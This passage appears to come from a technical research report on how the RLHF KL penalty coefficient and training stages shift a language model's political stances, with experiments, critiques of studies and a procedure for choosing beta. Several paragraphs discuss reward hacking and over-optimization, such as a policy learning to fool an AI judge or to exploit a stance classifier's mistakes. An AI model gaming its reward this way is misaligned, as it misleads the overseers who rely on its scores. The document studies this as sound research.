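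The minimum KL divergence in the formula does not depend on the length of the response. If the first word determines the stance, a policy can diverge from the reference model on that word alone and then continue exactly as the reference model would, for 20 tokens or 1,000. If the stance emerges over several sentences, the divergence is spread over more tokens, but the minimum total stays the same.

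With a reward advantage of 0.1, raising a stance's frequency from 30% to 90% increases the average reward by 0.06, which is more than the penalty of 0.04. The optimum is 76%, where the reward minus the penalty is slightly higher. The penalty is better at keeping rare stances from becoming dominant. At the same reward advantage, going from 2% to 90% would add more penalty than reward.

Real runs use much more KL than the minimum needed to go from 30% to 90%. Ziegler and colleagues targeted 8 nats in one experiment with responses of only 24 tokens. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which used PPO to control writing style, the researchers discarded runs that ended above 20 because they associated larger values with repetitive text that exploited the reward. At 0.15 per token, the midpoint of the range in *Pixelis*, a 200-token response would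 total 30 nats. The minimum for the shift from 30% to 90% is about a tenth of the 8 nats, 4% of the 20 and under 3% of the 30.

The change is even harder to see in the training log, which usually shows the average KL over all prompts. If 1% of the prompts concern immigration and the policy shifts this way on all of them, the average rises by as little as 0.008 nats, which is too small to notice in a run that ends at 8 or 20 nats.

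A low enough KL guarantees stable opinions, but the required level is impractically low. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of answers to a prompt that take a given stance can change by at most the square root of half the KL on that prompt. To rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points, the KL would have to stay below 0.005 nats. At 8 nats, the inequality allows any change. Longer answers or a new layout could account for all of a high total KL, so a high total isn't evidence of a changed opinion.

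Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, describe a similar imbalance in mathematical reasoning. They divide a model's output into long passages of working and short decisions about whether to accept an answer or try again. A passage adds hundreds of log-ratios to the penalty and a decision adds about one, so they conclude that the penalty heavily constrains the working and leaves the decisions relatively free. They tested their theory on arithmetic, not opinions. A few tokens can determine a stance, as they can one of these decisions, but the penalty on those tokens is no smaller than on others with the same log-ratio.

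### The penalty does not correct the reward

The KL penalty usually keeps the model close to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, so a higher β also preserves more of any opinion shift that SFT caused. The penalty doesn't correct a reward model that wrongly favors one side. If the reward model gives all responses with the same stance the same score, changing β changes the size of the shift PPO causes but not its direction.

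The penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but this too does little to limit shifts in opinion. Tang and colleagues prove that the average error in the reward is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data multiplied by a coverage factor, which grows as the policy moves away from that data. If the data came from the reference model, the smallest-KL move that raises an opinion's share of responses from 30% to 90% gives a factor of 1.65, compared with 1 for no move. The training data includes plenty of responses on both sides, so the reward model's scores may be about as accurate as before, by its raters' standards, even though the policy's opinion has reversed. The factor is 6.4 for a move from 2% to 90%.

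### Over-optimization

Most research on the limits of the penalty concerns quality, not opinions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against a second, imperfect reward model, the proxy. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimization, meaning that further training raises the policy's score but makes it worse at what the score should measure.

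*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that the earlier work fitted to reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted constants,

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The score peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The 2024 study found that the same formula also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

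Adding a KL penalty did not help in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty coefficient β, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

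The KL penalty coefficient β and early stopping are not interchangeable for controlling opinions, because a KL penalty tends to restore the original ratio between equally scored stances and stopping early does not. A gold score can also fail to reveal a shift in opinions. If the gold model favors the same opinions as the proxy, its score will rise as the policy moves toward them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identified a more extreme failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose the reference model would write a certain nonsense string with probability e^−50, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. A policy that writes the string 1% of the time gains 10 units of average reward with a KL of 0.44 nats, for which the penalty is only 0.02 at a β of 0.05. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, a policy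 can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL while being no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better. Opinions can shift without such large errors, because a steady reward advantage of 0.1 is enough.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose an alternative to staying close to the reference model. They assume that every score may be wrong by a limited amount and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the policy that would be best under the true scores. Their method has no explicit KL penalty, and its highest gold score on new prompts was 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO.

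The idealized version of this method treats close scores differently from PPO. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1 and the total error allowance is 0.2, the formula gives the higher-scoring response 75% of the probability and the other 25%, regardless of which one the reference model preferred. If the allowance is 0.1 or less, the higher-scoring response gets all of it. A large enough allowance might protect a minority stance that scores nearly as well, but the experiments did not measure stances.

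### Experiments that vary β

Bhatia and colleagues tested how β affects opinions under PPO by varying it for a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. They tracked the share of supportive responses on abortion, immigration and climate change. The policy's stances stayed close to the SFT model's when β was large and drifted further when it was smaller. The direction of this effect agrees with the log-odds rule.

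They also suggest that the penalty explains why PPO barely moved this model's stances at their main setting, a β of 0.05. I doubt this is the whole explanation. The calculation above shows that this value gives little protection, and with the same listed β, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 percentage points in a run that started from a model trained on a different SFT dataset. The WildChat model started out mostly neutral, which slows learning. PPO's learning rate was also a twentieth of DPO's, although the two algorithms use it differently.

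The same study found that β had the opposite effect in DPO, where smaller values kept the model closer to the reference. This contradicts the exact solution, in which a smaller β permits a larger shift. Stopping training before convergence might explain the result, because β also multiplies the gradient of DPO's loss, so a larger value can move the model further at first. Whatever the cause, developers should not reuse a β from one algorithm in the other.

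Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, report exact figures, but for supervised fine-tuning with an added KL penalty rather than PPO. They trained two models of about three billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and measured changes in safety, truthfulness, sycophancy, consistency of stances and other behavior. The table covers 112 combinations of model, task and measure. A combination counts as shifted if a statistical test showed a change of more than 5 percentage points.

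| β | Average absolute change (percentage points) | Combinations shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

A β of 0.05 made little difference, and halving the average change took a β of 0.5. These values don't transfer to PPO, where β competes with a reward rather than a supervised loss. The penalty also undid improvements as well as damage, and this result probably does transfer, because the penalty pulls the model toward the reference regardless of which behavior is better.

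### Does a higher β make a model more neutral?

A higher KL coefficient, β, can preserve neutrality if the reference model is already neutral. Suppose the reference is an SFT model that gives neutral responses 80% of the time and supportive ones 20% of the time, and the reward model scores supportive responses 0.1 higher. The optimal policy is then neutral 35% of the time at a β of 0.05 and 71% of the time at a β of 0.2.

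In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the KL penalty itself drives a model toward neutral language. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how much the summaries' sentiment scores varied. Lower variance means more uniformly neutral summaries.

| Model | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT model |
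|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.210 | – |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO, β = 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The reference model was the least neutral of the four, so its neutrality can't explain the result. Increasing β should eventually bring the variance back up to the reference model's 0.210, yet the variance fell further with each increase. This could happen over a limited range of β if the reward favors neutral summaries overall but a few emotional ones score extremely well. Even then, the penalty would not be the cause, because it discourages the policy from departing from the reference model's use of emotional words and so works against their suppression.

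The main evidence that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words is a calculation that attributes the effect to different parts of PPO's objective. Krasitskii and colleagues state that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative effect on these words. Their table gives negative shares of 0.58 for the reward model, 0.82 for the penalty and 0.75 for clipping. Each component's negative and positive shares add up to 1, so 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effect, not the penalty's share of the total suppression. The formula is also flawed because it differentiates the penalty's log-ratio with respect to each token's log-probability, and that derivative is 1 for every token, emotional or not.

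The abstract also reports a 30–40% loss of variance, which matches none of the three PPO runs. The study gives no measured KL values, so readers can't check whether a higher β kept the policy closer to the reference model. One result supports the researchers' account. When they relaxed the penalty on emotional words, variance rose from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. An error in how the code applied the penalty could produce both patterns, but the paper doesn't show whether there was one.

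Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the PPO versions more neutral, so PPO may well have made the tone more neutral. The claim about β needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it. Even if replicated, it would tell us only about sentiment, because a calmly worded summary can still take a side.

### Training without a penalty and resetting the reference

Some developers have dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, cite the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. The penalty slows learning and may not improve the result. They warn that leaving it out is riskier when a reward model or an AI judge provides the score, as one of them must for contested questions. Without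 a penalty, nothing in the objective limits a shift toward the higher-scoring stance, so the learning rate, the clipping and the length of the run determine how far the model shifts.

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy greatly changes the score. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward. Their method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, including one in which the policy would otherwise have learned to fool an AI judge. However, they do not show that it keeps a policy from settling in a flat region where the reward is wrong. A reward model that scores one side slightly higher across thousands of ordinary responses probably creates such a region.

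The developer can also keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference model, replacing it with a recent copy of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets led to flatter regions, where the reward was more accurate, and improved results on a summarization task.

Resets weaken the KL penalty's protection of opinions because the shifts from each round add up. If each round runs to its optimum, the log-odds rule applies again from where the previous round ended. With a reward advantage of 0.1 and β at 0.2, a stance goes from 30% to 41% in the first round. After four rounds it reaches 76%, the same as after one round with β at 0.05, and after ten it reaches 98%.

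The stance shift would be hard to notice in the training log, because in each of the first four rounds it adds only about 0.03 nats to the KL from the latest reference. Yet the policy ends up 0.45 nats from the original SFT model. Developers who reset the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original SFT model and measure KL and stances against it as well.

### A procedure for choosing β

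No value of β is safe for every run, because its effect depends on the reward model and the starting policy. The following procedure tests both. Its numerical limits are examples.

1. **Fix the reward scale.** Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. This makes values of β easier to compare between reward models.

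2. **Calculate a cautious starting value.** Divide the reward gap from the audit by the largest acceptable change in log-odds. If a stance starts at 30% and should not exceed 35%, the log-odds may rise by 0.23, so a gap of 0.1 requires a β of about 0.44. Using the upper end of the gap's confidence interval allows for error in the audit. If scores vary a lot within each stance, the general formula is safer than the average gap.

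3. **Sweep β around the usual values and the cautious one.** A reasonable set is 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with at least two random seeds for each, since runs with the same β can end in different places. A fixed β makes the results easier to interpret than an adaptive one.

4. **Track stances and KL together.** At regular checkpoints, measure the stance distribution for each topic, including topics absent from the training prompts. Calculate KL on the test questions separately from the average over the training batch, where a change on a few prompts would disappear.

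5. **Set two limits before the run and stop at whichever comes first.** The KL limit can be the point at which human ratings of quality peaked in a pilot run. The stance limit might be a change of 10 percentage points on any topic. It has to exceed the difference that appears when one checkpoint takes the test twice. With 11 topics and dozens of checkpoints, some false alarms are likely, so a second sample of responses should confirm the change before the run ends.

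6. **Compare the runs at equal quality.** A run with a high β may have stable opinions only because it has learned less. Among checkpoints that human raters judge equally good, choose the one whose stances have moved least.

If every run exceeds the stance limit before its responses become good enough, a different β won't solve the problem, and the developer has to change the preference data or the reward model.

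## Finding which training stage moved the opinions

A finished chat model's opinions may come from its pretraining text, its supervised fine-tuning or its preference training, and you can't tell which by testing only the finished model. If supervised fine-tuning caused an opinion, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, during PPO will help to preserve it. Experiments have mostly traced the largest shifts to supervised fine-tuning, but in one set of results, PPO raised opposition by more than 30 percentage points on eight of 11 topics.

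### The first comparisons

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions. Many of these gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels marking which answer showed the tested behavior. The researchers then tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after anywhere from 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. More RLHF made the models express stronger views on gun rights and immigration.

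Testing the same models at several points in training is a good design. It showed that sycophancy was about as strong in models with no RLHF, so RLHF was not its main source. The political result is harder to interpret because a model with no RLHF may not yet answer questions like an assistant, and some of the change could come from learning to do that. Without a second training run on a different reward, we also can't tell whether the raters' preferences favored the political positions the models moved toward or whether RLHF made the models more emphatic in general.

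*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public, including 60 demographic groups, on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. The base models' answers were closer to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the answers of models tuned with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

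The study could not show that PPO caused this difference. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, while its predecessors text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated model responses. Outsiders could not test the checkpoint that text-davinci-003's PPO training started from. The base models were also a weak baseline, since their answers to multiple-choice surveys depend heavily on the order of the options.

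### Large, early shifts in supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues had access to every checkpoint because they did the training themselves. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters, and Qwen3 with four and eight billion) on two datasets separately. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with ChatGPT. Stanford's Alpaca dataset supplied about 47,000 instruction-response pairs, all written by text-davinci-003.

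The table shows how far supervised fine-tuning moved the smaller Llama model's stances on V-PRISM, the test set described earlier.

| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Progressive economic policy | −0.38 | +0.66 | −0.28 | +0.03 | +0.14 | −0.17 |
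| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Training on WildChat made the model more neutral on all 11 topics, by an average of 0.41. Training on Alpaca had smaller effects and mostly moved the model toward support. On most topics the drift time was 0.09, so the stances were already near their highest or lowest values about a tenth of the way through training.

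The opinions shifted toward the stances most common in the data. Bhatia and colleagues classified samples of both datasets and found that 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. Neither was designed to teach political positions, but the model learns the stances in the examples along with the format.

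WildChat's responses came from ChatGPT and Alpaca's from text-davinci-003, both of which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. One of the Qwen models fine-tuned on WildChat began its answer about stopping immigration by disclaiming personal opinions, as ChatGPT often does. Nearly all of text-davinci-003's answers about Biden expressed approval of him. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have passed on stances that PPO had produced at OpenAI. Nobody has tested this for these datasets, but it is a reason to check who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples before concluding that human feedback had no part in a shift.

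### Small shifts on ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model, and it changes the model little further once the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin. The preference data were about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains AI ratings of model responses, and the same number from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

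For PPO, a reward model was trained for one pass over the pairs, then the policy was trained for three passes over the data. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, the batch size was 32, and β was 0.05. Training updated all of the policy's parameters and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

On abortion, none of the three methods much changed the stances of the three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues describe the results across topics as minimal to no drift, which understates at least one shift. PPO on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.20. That is much less than the 0.73 rise in neutrality on abortion during supervised fine-tuning, but more than the larger margin of error calculated earlier for V-PRISM, about 0.14.

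They explain the generally small shifts by the small stance gap in the preference data. To measure the gap, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the stance probabilities of the two responses in each pair:

stance gap = √( (difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in oppose)² )

If the chosen response is 70% support and 30% neutral, and the rejected one is 60% support and 40% neutral, the gap is 0.14. If one is entirely supportive and the other entirely opposed, the gap is at its maximum of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had small gaps. The responses in a pair usually differed in length, tone or style, so the reward model learned little about stance from the choice between them.

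This explanation is plausible, but the distance doesn't show whether the chosen or the rejected response was more supportive. Suppose every pair set a supportive response against an opposing one, and raters chose each side half the time. Every gap would be as large as possible, but the choices would favor neither stance. Now suppose only 5% of pairs differed in stance, but raters chose the supportive response in every one of them. A histogram of the distances would show almost no gap, but the reward model could still learn to prefer support. A small but consistent preference like this might explain the shift on climate action. A developer should therefore also calculate the signed difference, chosen minus rejected, for each stance and topic.

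### Preference data built to disagree

To test whether a larger stance gap would produce larger shifts, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two responses in each pair disagreed. They selected 9,453 prompts on the V-PRISM topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, answered each prompt twice, once instructed to support a position strongly and once instructed to oppose it. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the responses followed the instructions. They confirmed that most pairs had a substantial stance gap.

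They then labeled the same pairs in two ways, marking the supporting response as chosen in one version and the opposing response as chosen in the other. They trained models on each version with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table gives the change in the rewarded stance, averaged over all 11 topics using the results in the paper's appendix.

| Starting model | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
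| Llama 3B fine-tuned on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3B fine-tuned on WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B fine-tuned on WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B fine-tuned on WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Model fine-tuned on Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Model fine-tuned on Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

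The DPO results support the stance-gap explanation. DPO barely changed the Llama model's opinions on ordinary preference data, but changed them a lot when the chosen and rejected responses disagreed.

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO shifts a model only partway when the chosen stance is rare in the starting model. The immigration results fit this conclusion, since rewarding opposition raised it by 0.46 in the Llama model. The abortion results don't, because the model started out mostly neutral and DPO still moved it far in either direction. Rewarding opposition to abortion raised opposition by 0.90 and lowered neutrality by 0.85, while rewarding support raised support by 0.84.

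### Does PPO preserve the stances from fine-tuning?

PPO largely preserved the stances from supervised fine-tuning in the two models fine-tuned on WildChat. The largest change in any stance was a 0.14 rise in opposition to the death penalty in the Llama model, and most changes were 0.05 or less.

It does not hold after fine-tuning on Alpaca when PPO rewarded opposition:

| Topic | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
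|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive economic policy | −0.31 | −0.23 | +0.54 |
| Religion and spirituality | −0.39 | −0.11 | +0.50 |
| Climate action | −0.41 | −0.02 | +0.42 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | −0.53 | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Abortion | −0.34 | −0.01 | +0.35 |
| Death penalty | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.23 |

On average, PPO raised opposition more than DPO did in this setting. Under PPO, the share of neutral answers on immigration, abortion and climate action hardly changed, so the model switched sides rather than just taking a side more often. In DPO's large shifts on abortion from WildChat, by contrast, nearly all the new supporting or opposing answers replaced neutral ones.

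An earlier version of the paper reports Alpaca results for two models, Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B, and all 198 drift magnitudes are identical to two decimal places, although the drift times differ. Two separately trained models would not match so exactly, so one set was probably copied by mistake. A later version from 2026 still includes the large shifts, but they should count as evidence from only one model, and it is unclear which.

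A few entries are also hard to interpret because of the topic labels. On "racism", rewarding opposition lowered support by 0.28, which implies that the Alpaca-tuned model had previously supported racism in at least 28% of its answers. The classifier, GPT-4o, probably counted some sympathetic discussions of race as support. Topics with clearer labels don't have this problem. When Bhatia and colleagues reclassified 25,000 responses with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its classifications matched GPT-4o's on 93% of them.

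Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the shift. The Alpaca-tuned Llama model scored about 52% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and between 52% and 53% after the two PPO runs. If the large stance changes occurred in this model, PPO reversed many of its expressed opinions without reducing the knowledge it could recall.

### Why the starting model and the rewarded side might matter

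The KL penalty alone can't explain why the results differed so much between the WildChat and Alpaca runs, since β was 0.05 in both. Learning rate doesn't fully explain PPO's small effect on the WildChat models either, because SimPO used the same rate and still raised support by 0.15 to 0.17.

A more likely explanation is how often the starting model produced the rewarded stance, because PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The appendix doesn't list the starting shares for these runs, but the changes limit what they could have been, since a share can't fall by more than its starting value or rise above 100%.

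PPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.35 in the Alpaca-tuned model but only 0.01 in the WildChat-tuned Llama model. The two models started with different levels of opposition. DPO lowered the WildChat model's neutral share by as much as 0.86 and its supporting share by 0.05, so its opposing share must have started at about 0.09 or less. Rewarding support lowered the Alpaca model's opposing share by 0.17, so that share must have started at about 0.17 or more. In the idealized two-stance calculation, a stance that starts at 0.17 gains probability about three times as fast as one that starts at 0.09. This is consistent with the direction of the difference between the models, but the observed difference is much larger than threefold.

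Neutral answers might account for more of the difference. The synthetic pairs contained responses for and against each position, but no balanced ones. The reward model may have given neutral answers similar scores whichever side they discussed first. If a policy wrote almost only neutral answers, its rewards would then vary little and it would learn slowly. This is an inference from the training data, since the study doesn't report the reward models' scores for neutral responses. Neutrality also can't explain the whole difference, because the WildChat model was at least 79% neutral on the death penalty too, yet PPO shifted it most on that topic.

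It is even harder to explain why rewarding opposition moved the Alpaca-tuned model so much more than rewarding support. On gender equality, the model may have had little room to become more supportive, since support started at 53% or more. But on abortion, it had room to move in either direction. DPO lowered support by 46 percentage points in one run and raised it by 41 in the other, so support must have started between 46% and 59%. PPO therefore had plenty of supporting and nonsupporting answers to compare, yet it raised support by only 11 points when support was rewarded and lowered it by 34 when opposition was rewarded.

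The two reward models might have had score gaps of different sizes. Each starts from a language model that already has leanings and trains for only one pass, so it could learn one set of labels better than the other, even though swapping every label should in theory reverse the gap without changing its size. One PPO run might also have moved unusually far from the reference model by chance. The tables give a single result for each condition, and Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs with identical settings could end at quite different distances from the reference model. Publishing the reward gaps and repeating the Alpaca runs with new seeds would help separate these explanations.

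### Preference training in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows a different pattern. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the seven-billion-parameter Instruct version and found that safety-related values became more prominent during supervised fine-tuning and less prominent during DPO.

*Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the project, describes the test, which contains 43,960 requests. Each request involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". An AI judge scored how strongly each answer favored either value. A Bradley–Terry model then turned these scores into a ranking of all the values at each training stage.

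The ranking changed most during the supervised fine-tuning that taught the model to follow instructions and during DPO. It changed less in an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, and least in the final reinforcement learning stage. The researchers suggest that the last stage did little because its rewards all depended on things that could be verified, such as whether the answer to a math problem was right. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't infer from it how PPO with a preference-based reward model would behave at the same stage.

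Differences in what the tests measured may explain much of the apparent conflict between the DPO result and the finding that preference training does little after supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found that most of the value change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answer that best showed the value was usually a refusal. A model that stops refusing will therefore rank lower on all of these values, even if its position on immigration or taxation hasn't changed.

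To reduce this effect, the researchers wrote a second test with requests less likely to cause refusals. Value changes still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. This suggests that the values are linked by a broader tendency toward caution. It also means a change in 50 rankings isn't 50 independent changes in the model's values.

The data also matter. Ordinary preference pairs had little stance gap in the experiments on V-PRISM, whereas Olmo's DPO data evidently contained a consistent signal about compliance. Sun and colleagues used only the dataset and the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to predict which values would rise or fall. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order. The researchers think the method mainly detected the model's reduced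 tendency to refuse.

In the longer study, the researchers trained the fine-tuned Olmo model with DPO on about 16,000 pairs, then repeated the training from the same starting model with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, as in the synthetic stance experiment. The original data made the model less cautious, while the swapped data made it more cautious and changed its values more. The larger shift therefore reinforced the model's existing tendency, whereas in the PPO runs after Alpaca the larger shift went against the starting stance. Training is apparently not consistently stronger in either direction.

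They also found that the effect of DPO can't always be predicted from the labels alone. The chosen responses in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data were safer than the rejected ones, but training on these pairs made Olmo less safe. The researchers explain that the chosen responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself. PPO would be less prone to this problem because it compares responses the policy has just written, though its reward model could fail in other ways.

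### Pretraining or post-training?

Studies that examine earlier training stages attribute more of a model's opinions to pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew large random samples from the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and used a classifier to label each document's political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage, and the pretraining data contained much more political material than the post-training data. The data's dominant stance on a policy issue correlated strongly with the models' stance.

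This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that pretraining matters most. The pretraining and post-training data both leaned left, so a correlation with one is partly a correlation with the other. The amount of political text in a stage is also a poor guide to its influence. Alpaca had only 47,000 training examples, far less text than a pretraining corpus, yet fine-tuning on it changed stances within the first few hundred steps. An experiment to test whether pretraining matters most would have to change the political content of the pretraining data and repeat the later stages unchanged.

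A May 2026 study of seven base models and their chat versions traced geopolitical bias to post-training. Such comparisons can show that something after pretraining changed the answers, but they can't show that PPO did, because the chat versions have usually gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, sometimes several rounds of each. The chat models also answer questions more readily than the base models, which can reveal a bias the base model already had.

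These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. As shown earlier, when neutral answers become rarer, one side's lead over the other can grow in percentage points while the ratio between the two sides stays the same. If post-training had this effect, a study of the ratio would correctly trace it to the pretraining data, while a study of the lead would correctly trace much of it to post-training.

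The findings conflict on preference training. Stances barely moved in most of the runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, while Olmo's values changed a lot during DPO. Bhatia and colleagues note that a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini also traced that model's safety properties to supervised fine-tuning, which makes Olmo look more like the exception. But the studies used different models, data and tests. Running V-PRISM on Olmo's published checkpoints would take little effort and would show whether its political stances moved along with its refusals.

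The effect of PPO can depend on the fine-tuning that came before it, so a developer can't assign each stage a fixed share of the responsibility, even with a complete set of checkpoints. When opposition to immigration was rewarded, PPO raised it by 0.37 after fine-tuning on Alpaca but by 0.08 or less after fine-tuning on WildChat. A developer can say how much PPO added to a particular SFT model under a particular reward, but that figure may not apply to another pipeline.

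### The comparison needed to blame PPO

Testing the model just before and just after PPO shows how far its stances moved during that stage, but not why. PPO might have moved them because the reward model favored one side, or because the reward model favored direct answers and the SFT model leaned one way when answering directly. Telling these explanations apart requires a second PPO run from the same SFT checkpoint, with a reward that doesn't favor any stance.

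The control should keep the rest of the reward, including any preference for clear, long or confident answers. A constant reward would be a poor control because it would remove those effects too. For the synthetic dataset, flipping a coin to decide which response in each pair counts as chosen would remove any consistent reward for a side. For ordinary data, the developer can correct the reward model's scores directly:

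neutral reward = r(y) − β × ln( average of exp(r/β) over the SFT model's responses with the same stance as y )

The average is calculated separately for each prompt. After this correction, the average of exp(reward/β) is 1 for every stance. The optimal policy then has the same stance shares as the SFT model, by the general version of the log-odds rule, but still shifts probability toward higher-reward responses within each stance.

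Subtracting each stance's average score would not be enough to keep the stances' shares unchanged. In the earlier example, stance A had the higher average, but a few exceptional responses made stance B dominate at a β of 0.05. The formula subtracts 0.10 from A's scores and about 0.35 from B's, which keeps both shares where they started. The formula requires a large sample because the exceptional responses are rare.

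The corrected reward also needs a classifier to label each response's stance during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. In this example, a response with stance B gains 0.25 if the classifier labels it A. The researchers should therefore use a different classifier for the final test and have people check a sample.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose four runs with the ordinary reward raise opposition to immigration by 0.12, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.10, and four control runs raise it by 0.04, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.05. The averages are 0.12 and 0.04, and the difference of 0.08 estimates how much of the shift came from rewarding one stance over another, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.13. The remaining 0.04 also arose during PPO, but from something other than a direct reward for the stance. With only one run of each kind,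 the measured difference could have ranged from 0.03 to 0.16.

Both versions must use the same prompts, β, learning rate and number of steps. They should also be compared at the same step, because picking each run's best-looking checkpoint could hide or exaggerate a shift. Training with DPO on the same preference pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, can show whether PPO moves opinions more than DPO does in that setup.

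The Alpaca and WildChat results are a reason to repeat the whole comparison starting from at least two SFT models, with rewards that favor each side. Two starting models, three rewards (support, oppose and neutral) and four seeds make 24 PPO runs. On the synthetic dataset, each run would take about 890 batches at the settings Bhatia and colleagues used, which is feasible for a three-billion-parameter model.

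## Testing whether the shift lasts

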